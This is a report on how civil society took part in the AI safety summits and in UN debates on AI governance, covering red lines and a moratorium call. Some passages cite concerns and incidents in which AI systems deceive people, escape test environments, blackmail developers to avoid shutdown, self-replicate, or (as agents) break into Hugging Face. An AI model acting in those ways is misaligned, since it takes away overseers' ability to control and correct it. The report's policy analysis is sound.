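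Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and experts told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a letter that he had missed an opportunity. The Trades Union Congress and two British campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group, organised the letter, and Amnesty International and the AFL-CIO signed it. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that a "closed door event" would focus on remote existential risks while companies that built the systems helped to shape the rules. The signatories wanted governments to deal with algorithms that fire workers or mark down loan applicants because of their postcode. They also wanted the people most exposed to such harms to have an equal say.

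Some of the groups admitted to the summit made a similar complaint. On the first day, twelve organisations and individuals issued a joint statement, which appears in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They objected to "framing a narrow section of the AI industry as the primary experts on AI", warning that this would concentrate power further and lead to rules unfit for their purpose. They asked governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, and give regulators the power to punish companies.

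The twelve argued that a state without institutions to handle current harms would be unprepared for future ones. They did not ask governments to ignore future dangers. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the complaint did not come only from people who dismiss those risks.

The governments at Bletchley concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident. China and the United States agreed to the text, and New Zealand joined a year later. The governments also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but the work they planned was about frontier risk.

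According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several governments and developers agreed at the summit that states would test the next generation of models before release. Governments also backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Participants discussed putting voluntary promises into law and requiring developers to prove that a model was safe before deploying it, but left both ideas for later summits.

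The same summary records that many participants wanted present harms addressed as urgently as harms from frontier AI. Jeni Tennison, who directs Connected by Data, wrote in the Deccan Herald that the few civil society guests had visibly influenced the summary. Their complaint at Bletchley therefore affected the summary, though the programme of work stayed the same.

Civil society had even less room in Seoul. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments and 18 industry bodies as participants, but only nine from academia and civil society. Of the twelve who had signed the complaint at Bletchley, only the Ada Lovelace Institute was on the list.

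The Seoul summit produced the series' most specific promises by companies, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Leading developers promised to publish frameworks defining what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Governments were less united. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement.

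The AI Now Institute acknowledged in 2026 that the Bletchley declaration and the promises companies made in Seoul had won praise. It objected that voluntary promises can create an illusion of progress, and that these ones covered a narrow range of future risks and left out labour, competition and children's safety.

### Paris turns to investment

France did more to answer the complaint about who counted as an expert. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists more than 700 participants in five working groups, and 800 companies and civil society organisations that France consulted. The working group on AI governance ran for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier.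 But Hickok and colleagues judge that the working groups' influence varied and that their members had limited access to the main summit.

The French theme of AI in the public interest gave critics of big technology companies a chance to make their case. According to the AI Now Institute, many groups argued that public money for open AI would achieve little unless governments also acted against the dominance of a few firms. President Emmanuel Macron's praise for French AI companies got more press coverage than these arguments. France also announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. *France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, mentions this figure alongside the country's aim of attracting money to its AI sector.

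Safety was no longer the central theme of the final statement, but one of many subjects it listed. In a passage that ThePrint reproduced, the signatories called for "global reflection" on safety, sustainable development, innovation, gender equality, linguistic diversity, intellectual property and several other subjects. By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs signed, including China.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the text. The US government did not immediately explain its decision, but Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit against "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported. Britain, which had started the series as a safety summit, had nearly the opposite objection: it found the text too weak. A government spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said that the text lacked practical clarity on global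 governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security.

### New Delhi opens the doors, except on the main day

India was the first Global Majority country to host a summit. In December 2025, a minister told India's parliament that the meeting would produce recommendations for the long term, not "immediate binding regulations" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). More than 100 countries took part in seven preparatory working groups (Press Information Bureau, 2026). India also let outside organisations run official events and opened the summit to the general public.

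Before the summit began, Gupta (2026), the founder of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed its programme of 793 public events in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*. Government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations ran another 35 per cent, leaving about a quarter for everyone else. Company chiefs had a round table and world leaders had a plenary, but Gupta found no comparable event for unions or human rights defenders.

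#### How many people came?

Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives the Indian government's final figure as about 600,000 people in person between 16 and 21 February, with more than 900,000 views online. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave lower figures during the summit. He spoke of more than 70,000 people on 17 February, according to Voice&Data's *Vaishnaw apologises for Day 1 chaos at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and claimed over 500,000 by the evening of 20 February, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026).

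Timing explains most of the gap, because the numbers kept rising through the week and the government added a day. It is less clear what an intermediate figure of 250,000 counts. *Over 2.5 Lakh At AI Summit In Delhi On Day 2* (Mukesh, 2026) quotes the minister giving it as a single day's attendance, while *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21* (Outlook Business, 2026) gives nearly the same number for everyone who had toured the exhibition so far. The running total fits better with the roughly 300,000 registrations the minister announced at the same time. Those registrations also suggest that the final figure of 600,000 counts people who came on several days more than once, although more people may have registered later.

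In the Brookings Institution article *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) compare New Delhi's 600,000 participants with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The British government put the Bletchley figure at about 150. The comparison shows little about influence, because Bletchley's guests were delegates at closed discussions, while many of New Delhi's were visitors to a public exhibition. Tennison wrote that the New Delhi organisers had brought in students to raise the numbers.

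#### Who got into the room?

The summit closed to the public on 19 February, the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. Heads of state and company executives attended, but civil society was not allowed in, according to Hickok and colleagues. Alanoca and Okolo report that the summit dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that the only all-women panel, which included two critics of the industry, got the last session of the last day in a distant room.

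One of those critics was Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who, like Okolo, had signed the complaint at Bletchley. Nelson welcomed people being able to attend without an invitation, but pointed out that civil society was absent from the main discussions on a day when the heads of technology companies were present.

Alanoca and Okolo use "corporate capture" partly to mean that companies get to define the terms of the debate. For instance, a government might announce that it has achieved "AI sovereignty" after building public services on a closed American system that it can't inspect. Civil society could challenge that use of the word if it were present. Their article is a commentary by two participants in the wider debate, but Gupta's count of the programme supports their point about who set the agenda.

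The Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance initiative (MAP-AI) tried to address a more basic obstacle, the cost of travel. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and rights groups, runs it with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. According to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*, MAP-AI helped four dozen academics and civil society experts from the Global Majority travel to New Delhi. Nearly 300 people joined its forum on 16 February. The next day, more than 400 people, including officials and company staff, came to a public meeting that India recognised as a satellite event.

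Hickok and colleagues, who lead the two organisations behind MAP-AI, write that civil society now gets invitations to speak but still has almost no part in setting agendas or making decisions. They have an interest in saying so, because they want backing for more work of this kind, but the history of the declaration supports their claim. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated in Brussels on 10 February, matches the final text except for small corrections of spelling and grammar. Governments had settled the wording six days before the summit opened, so nothing MAP-AI's experts said that week could have changed it.

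#### What did governments sign?

The number of signatories grew after the summit ended. It stood at 88 on 21 February (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought it to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia and Iran, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris.

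The word "safety" occurs a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration. In the text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) published by India's embassy in Belgrade, the words "safety", "risk" and "rights" do not appear, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary, industry-led measures. Most of the text is about access to computing, skills, science and economic growth.

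In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, found safety advocates divided. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

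Human rights campaigners were also unhappy. In Amnesty International's *Global/India*, a statement released as the summit closed, Erika Guevara Rosas called the whole series "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections for rights. She said world leaders had praised India's technology and overlooked its use in surveillance. Amnesty had earlier documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that denied thousands of people help with food, income and housing. Amnesty's test is severe, since none of the four hosts had set out to write binding law. Still, a leading rights group and a leading campaign against extinction both left New Delhi without what they wanted.

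### Did the wider agenda bring countries in or push safety out?

One argument for the wider agenda is that more countries signed. Bletchley had 28 signatories, three of them African, while the embassy's list for New Delhi has 87, twelve of them African. Hickok and colleagues credit the broader summits with helping to put fairness and national control over AI on the international agenda. Wider participation can also make models safer. If developers test a model mainly in English, they can miss failures that affect people who speak Yoruba or Bengali, a problem that the second promise in New Delhi addressed.

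The gain in influence was much smaller than the gain in numbers. In *India AI Impact Summit*, written for an African digital policy organisation, Nalwoga notes that only two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles. She counts 11 African signatories, one fewer than the embassy does, and suggests that the organisers either consulted Africans too little or chose an agenda that did not match African priorities. Nigeria, which attended the Bletchley summit, and South Africa are both missing from the embassy's list.

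At Bletchley, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and in Seoul they agreed to define risks they would not take. By New Delhi the agenda was wider, but companies made no new promise about what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. The New Delhi declaration also omits the proposals that participants at Bletchley had left for later, such as turning voluntary promises into law. Tennison later called Bletchley the closest the series had come to concrete government commitments with tangible requirements for technology companies. Her judgement carries particular weight because her organisation had helped to coordinate the letter against that summit.

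Safety did lose its central place at the summits, but it is hard to blame the countries that joined. The shift happened in Paris, where the host was a rich European country that wanted investment and the American government opposed regulation. In New Delhi the White House's Michael Kratsios again rejected centralised oversight of AI, according to Nolan, and urged other countries to build on American technology. At Bletchley, governments had discussed bias and inequality and still agreed on tests for frontier models. A broad agenda makes it easier for a host to leave out frontier risk, but the priorities of the hosts and the American government better explain why it was left out.

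This raises the question for campaigners of whether to keep attending the summits. The AI Now Institute raised it openly a month before the New Delhi summit, because fights over AI companies' power are often easier to win in national politics or against a local data centre. It still thought the summits were useful as a place to contest the industry's language. Alanoca and Okolo observe that side events have become a more regular meeting place for people who work on ethics and safety. Governments don't negotiate at those events, however.

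### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, so safety returns to the official aims alongside prosperity. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, is leading preparations as the government's delegate.

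Civil society can contribute earlier to the 2027 Geneva summit than it could to the one in New Delhi. Anyone from government, business, research or civil society can join consultations held as part of Road to Geneva, a series of preparatory events. Organisers had already collected views at an invitation-only round table on 1 April 2026 and through an open call for written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. At the first UN Global Dialogue in July, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes and said Switzerland would focus on the participation of developing countries, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for ‘genuinely multi-stakeholder’ process in AI governance*.

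The government has also responded to worries about corporate influence. Sponsors may cover part of the core summit's cost of about 6 million Swiss francs. PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bundesrates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* reports a rule that sponsors get no say over the agenda or the political results. Alanoca and Okolo also want civil society to have a role in designing the agenda and to get help with visas and costs in one of the world's most expensive cities. They are wary of AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's annual meeting in Geneva, where almost half of the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies. The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

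Swiss politicians disagree about how much to attempt at the summit. In its announcement, as reported by PCtipp, the government speaks of partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the summit. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wants an international basis for handling extreme risks from AI, like those for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would threaten the financial system. In a 25 November column in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey 2026), he also calls for independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. Members of every group in parliament have backed a motion for a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it. After some hesitation, the government has recommended that parliament adopt the motion.

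## How is AI safety presented at the United Nations?

The United Nations can keep discussing a theme after one summit host drops it, because it has permanent staff, written mandates and 193 member states. In September 2025, campaigners there asked governments for red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would prohibit outright. The UN later held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments instead prioritised building their countries' capacity to use AI. A year after the campaigners' request, the UN's human rights chief was also asking for red lines, and dozens of civil society groups and experts wanted work on the most powerful models to stop.

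### How outside groups get heard

The oldest route into the UN for civil society groups is accreditation. Under the UN Charter, the Economic and Social Council may consult non-governmental organisations, and a committee of 19 states recommends which of them should receive "consultative status". Groups with that status can attend many meetings, circulate written statements and make short speeches, most often at the Human Rights Council in Geneva. For example, the speaker list for the United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) includes Amnesty International and three other groups in a debate on Afghanistan. This route favours organisations that know UN procedure well, and the big rights groups know it better than campaigns against superintelligence do.

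The Global Dialogue was easier to enter. The United Nations invited academics, companies, engineers and civil society to suggest what it should cover and how it should run. Outside organisations could apply to co-chair a thematic session if they sent someone senior. According to a United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, co-chaired a session.

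The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the official release, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026). Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that civil society sent the largest share of submissions and that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They add that nobody knew how far the organisers would use the suggestions.

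Some access is informal and depends on an invitation. On 5 February 2026, five months before the Dialogue, a charity that supports the UN's work brought ambassadors, UN officials, companies and civil society together for a two-hour breakfast meeting in New York. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises their discussion about making the Dialogue credible. An advocate at such a meeting can speak to a diplomat before the diplomat's government has settled its position. Side events offer a similar chance later. The Dialogue's two co-chairs attended one that civil society groups held straight after the Dialogue closed.

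States can also include a group's wording in official texts. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, issued a joint statement on AI and human rights in 2025. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), an American legal nonprofit, says in *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI* that it contributed substantively to the wording and helped governments reach consensus. Groups tend to exaggerate this kind of influence, but a speaker in the transcript of IGF's *Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025) independently credited the Netherlands, Germany and ICNL with leading the work.

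Once governments have adopted a text, they repeat its ideas as their own policy. In July 2026 the same coalition told the Dialogue that AI governance must be based on international human rights law, as Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Groups worried about loss of control had no equally established bloc of friendly states to work through.

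### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it on 22 September 2025 in a speech that opened the General Assembly's High-Level Week, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* (2025). The slot was valuable because heads of state were in New York and most civil society groups never get to address them.

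CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* reports that over 200 prominent people backed the call at its launch. The organisers now count more than 300 people and over 90 organisations. Eleven of the people are former heads of state or ministers. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, as well as former UN human rights chief Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons.

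The list brings together groups that the summits had divided. PauseAI is on it, as is Connected by Data, which had helped organise the letter against Bletchley's focus on remote risks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. The Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, two Beijing research institutes and the AI developer Z.ai.

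The text combines harms that these groups usually raise separately. One sentence lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, security threats, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. The signatories then warn that some AI systems already deceive people and that humans will find it harder to keep meaningful control. They attribute the danger to AI's "current trajectory" rather than blaming anyone, and mention AI companies only as providers who should be accountable to shared thresholds.

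The organisers left scientists and diplomats to define the red lines, and explain in their FAQ that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Six of their ten examples concern what people do with AI, such as delegating nuclear launch decisions to it or using it for mass surveillance. The other four concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without permission. As with the 2023 sentence on extinction, leaving the details open made it easier for people who disagree with each other to sign, but it left diplomats with no draft to accept or reject.

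Signatories asked for an agreement that would be operational, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers defend the date by citing the pace of the technology and forecasts that AI may be able to spread across the internet by itself by about 2027. That left fifteen months, which is very little time for diplomacy. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the organisers cite as a precedent, is famous for its speed. Canada invited states to negotiate it in October 1996, they signed it in December 1997, and it took effect only in March 1999.

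The campaign's signatories asked for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but its organisers planned only to start a treaty process by then. It would begin with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing states launching them.

By mid-2026, the organisers had reported contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries. They say the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This agreement is encouraging, but people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines already tend to favour red lines.

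### The first Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue after promising it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired it.

Attendance figures for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance vary. The co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries immediately afterwards, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) gives later figures that are higher and probably more complete: more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations outside national governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals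 a widening US-China divide* (2026) calls the Dialogue the first AI forum in which all 193 member states took part, though by CADE's figures about 30 of them sent no delegation. Aneja and Gupta regret the absence of the United States, whose companies build many of the systems under discussion.

Governments and other participants discussed four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, gaps in access and capacity between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Loss of control had no theme of its own. The organisers paired safety with making national rules compatible and placed human oversight under human rights.

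#### What the scientists and the secretary-general said

The UN had also set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its preliminary report about a week before the Dialogue. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports the panel's warning that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. ICNL's *Five Questions on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says the panel also documented mass surveillance, manipulated information and AI-generated images of child abuse.

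Bengio, who signed the Global Call, and Ressa, who announced it, co-chair the panel. Campaigners for red lines want the panel to publish a brief on which lines are technically clear and verifiable, and they could hope for a sympathetic hearing. A government that opposes red lines could cite the co-chairs' links to the Call to question the panel's neutrality.

António Guterres, the secretary-general, came closest to the loss-of-control camp's concerns. In his opening speech, quoted in National Herald's *‘AI at runaway speed’*, he said that AI systems now make choices "with less and less human oversight" and that some lines "cannot be uncrossed". But he gave equal weight to other problems. His four priorities were safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, and he warned that a few companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent.

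#### What civil society brought

The groups that travelled to Geneva mostly talked about harms people already suffer. The charity 5Rights coordinated a statement in which more than 50 organisations and experts asked for ten measures to make AI safe for children, according to Save the Children. WITNESS, which helps people film human rights abuses, argued in *At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that generative AI makes genuine evidence less credible.

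Two coalitions from the Global Majority put the concentration of power first among their concerns and, unlike the Global Call, say who is responsible. In CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), they accuse the AI industry of reinforcing "neocolonial structures of development" and say that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity.

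Both coalitions then wrote a joint read-out with the Global Digital Rights Coalition, the civil society members of the Gender in Digital Coalition, and MAP-AI, the initiative that had paid for experts to travel to New Delhi. The Global Network Initiative published it on 31 July as the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The five groups wrote it to influence the co-chairs' official summary, so comparing the two documents gives a rough idea of their success. The right-hand column below covers the four "areas of emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

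| Subject | What the five coalitions asked for | What the co-chairs listed as emerging convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Stronger regulators as well as technical skills; data gathered with consent about people whom current datasets leave out | Investment in computing, data, skills and institutions, because access alone is not enough |
| Human rights | Recognition that existing law already applies to AI; checks before harm occurs; a way for victims to get redress | Attention to human rights throughout AI's life cycle |
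| Children | Action against manipulative design, with particular care over AI in schools | Protection of children from AI-related harms |
| Prohibitions | Bans or moratoria, with a list of examples | None listed |
| Companies' liability | Global cooperation to trace harms to design choices and assign responsibility | None listed |
| Environment | Mandatory assessments and public disclosure | None listed |
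| Participation | Help with visas, fair speaking roles, two weeks' notice of changes to panels | Multistakeholder engagement, in general terms |

The coalitions did best where their requests overlapped with what governments already wanted. Nothing in the right-hand column would require a particular company or state to stop doing anything. The co-chairs were looking for points of agreement, so they would naturally leave out a contested demand even if many speakers had raised it. eTrade for all reports that panellists did want human rights principles turned into "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines".

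ICNL's Zach Lampell praised the Dialogue for bringing governments, companies and civil society together instead of having them meet separately. But the five coalitions found few opportunities to engage governments directly, and too few women and Indigenous people among the speakers. Aneja and Gupta object that putting capacity ahead of safety and rights assumes that more AI is good for poor countries. They also object that neither the Dialogue nor the scientific panel clearly identified which companies and governments were causing the harms.

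#### How much attention did loss of control get?

The texts that came out of the Dialogue gave little space to loss of control. Neither the co-chairs' four areas of convergence nor the long read-out by the five coalitions mentions it. The coalitions come closest when they warn that the risk of harm grows as AI systems act more independently. In response, they want a human who can answer for each decision and a remedy for people it hurts. These measures would help someone refused a loan more than they would help engineers stop a system that resists shutdown.

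Participants took the subject further at the side event after the Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that they pressed for agreed red lines and for developers to have obligations regarding "controllability". They were largely from the rights and Global Majority networks behind MAP-AI, so the idea had begun to spread beyond the groups that specialise in it.

The Dialogue ended four days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The coalitions published their read-out after the attack, but nobody at the meeting could have discussed it.

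### The UN's rights chief and the moratorium call

The language had changed by 7 September 2026, when Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened a session of the Human Rights Council with a speech mostly about wars and repression. In the passage on AI, Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, said he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called AI too powerful if it escapes its test environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. He wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety "before it is too late", as quoted by Raja (2026), in *UN*.

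Türk said that, at a minimum, countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should agree on red lines, with independent verification. This group is much smaller than the 193 states invited to the Dialogue. It includes the United States, China and the few places that make advanced chips, and an agreement among them could work without waiting for the others. Türk also promised to write to AI companies.

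The warning was unusual for a human rights official because the harm had no victims yet. Türk also relied on people in the industry, whom DAIR and others distrust. But in the same speech he complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, and he raised its effects on jobs, democracy and the environment. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports that his office cited the Hugging Face attack. The Global Call had already made "red lines" a familiar phrase around the UN, but the attack gave him a more immediate reason to use it.

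Three weeks later, on 29 September, civil society groups went further and called for an immediate global moratorium on "frontier AI", in a statement reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). More than 60 organisations and experts supported the call, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The supporters include members of IFEX, an international network that defends freedom of expression, and describe their work as covering digital and labour rights, corporate accountability, racial and gender justice, education and the environment. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group, had signed the Global Call a year earlier.

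The signatories addressed three audiences. They asked governments to impose the moratorium and start negotiating a binding international agreement, companies to stop developing, deploying and selling frontier models, and investors to pause their financing. The moratorium would last until five conditions are met:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, and the models have working containment and shutdown mechanisms.
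- Companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies must prevent human rights and environmental harms, and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

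This is a far heavier demand than the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. The first condition alone requires countries to agree on international standards and set up bodies to apply them, which could take years.

The statement treats extinction and present harms as parts of one case. It says that "the harms are already here", mentions the existential threat that experts warn of, and then immediately lists fraud, surveillance, weapons, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth. In 2023, by contrast, DAIR and other critics treated talk of extinction as a distraction from such harms. On 30 September 2026, the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

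The signatories also cite AI developers who now accept the need to slow down. That is an accurate description of Altman, Musk and Amodei, but a less accurate one of the more than 1,200 AI company employees who had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI down if necessary, and did not ask for a pause. One of the employees, from Google, thought that deliberately slowing development could do more harm than good.

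The statement defines frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models that could cause severe or widespread harm, without giving a threshold of computing power or a test of ability. A legislator could read this as covering a few unreleased systems or most of the chatbots now on sale. The opening sentence also covers deployment, but the demand to governments mentions only development, financing and sale, so it is unclear whether the law should force companies to switch off models that people already use.

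### What governments had agreed by December 2026

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for. The organisers had hoped for a first endorsement of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, but the summit's declaration did not mention risk.

Some limits on AI existed before the campaign began, and its organisers cite them as foundations, though none would stop a company from building a system it cannot control. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. European Union law bans certain uses of AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, and China and the United States agreed that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear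 weapons.

A statement by 22 political leaders has come closest to the campaign's plan. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September 2026, and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore were among those who endorsed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and bring governments together when a model crosses a defined capability threshold.

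The leaders did not say where those thresholds should be, and their statement is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list when the leaders launched the statement. President Trump rejected global regulation in his speech to the General Assembly that month, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed international safeguards at the Security Council, according to El Cronista's *UN*.

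Outside the UN, six American companies signed a White House accord in September, with voluntary safety measures and no formal means of enforcement. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that about 400 scientists replied in October that voluntary promises were not enough, and asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thought Europe's AI Act was already enough to deal with rogue systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, blames the recent incidents mainly on bad engineering. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) concludes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

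### Do people who want red lines want the same ones?

Campaigners also agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests. The table compares the ten examples the Global Call's organisers give with the list in the five coalitions' read-out. Both lists are illustrative, so an omission shows a difference in emphasis, not necessarily opposition.

| Subject of the ban | Global Call's examples | Five coalitions' list |
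|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Mass surveillance | Biometric mass surveillance |
| Social scoring | Banned | Banned where it leads to harmful treatment |
| Weapons | Killing without meaningful human control and clear accountability | AI that enables lethal force; targeting without meaningful human control |
| Nuclear command | Handing launch authority or critical decisions to AI | Not listed |
| Weapons of mass destruction | AI that helps people develop them | AI that meaningfully increases the threat |
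| Deception | AI posing as human, hidden manipulation of children, mass persuasion at superhuman level | Manipulative or deceptive design |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Not listed |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Banned without human authorisation | Not listed |
| Shutdown | No system that people cannot immediately terminate | Not listed |

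Two cases show how the proposals differ. If a police force used an ordinary face-recognition system to track everyone in a city, both lists would ban that use, but the system is probably too simple to count as frontier AI, so the core of the moratorium would not cover it. If a laboratory trained a model that can improve itself without permission, and never released it, the moratorium and one of the Global Call's examples would prohibit that, but nothing on the five coalitions' list clearly would.

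The wording matters even where everyone condemns the same thing. Taken literally, the coalitions' phrase about AI that "enables lethal force" would cover software that suggests targets to a soldier who then decides whether to fire. The Global Call's example would allow that software if the soldier had meaningful control and someone was clearly accountable. In his September speech, Türk called for a ban on weapons that can take lives "without human involvement", which is narrower still, since an army could comply by having an operator press a button.

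The groups also disagree about what should count as a red line. The five coalitions want to apply international human rights law, under which a use must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Global Call's organisers point to company safety frameworks as an early form of red line, and those are based on measurements of a model's capabilities. Many of the companies' lines are also conditional. The Seoul commitments cover risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company may carry on once it judges its safeguards good enough. Campaigners against mass surveillance want the police to stop it, even if the safeguards improve.

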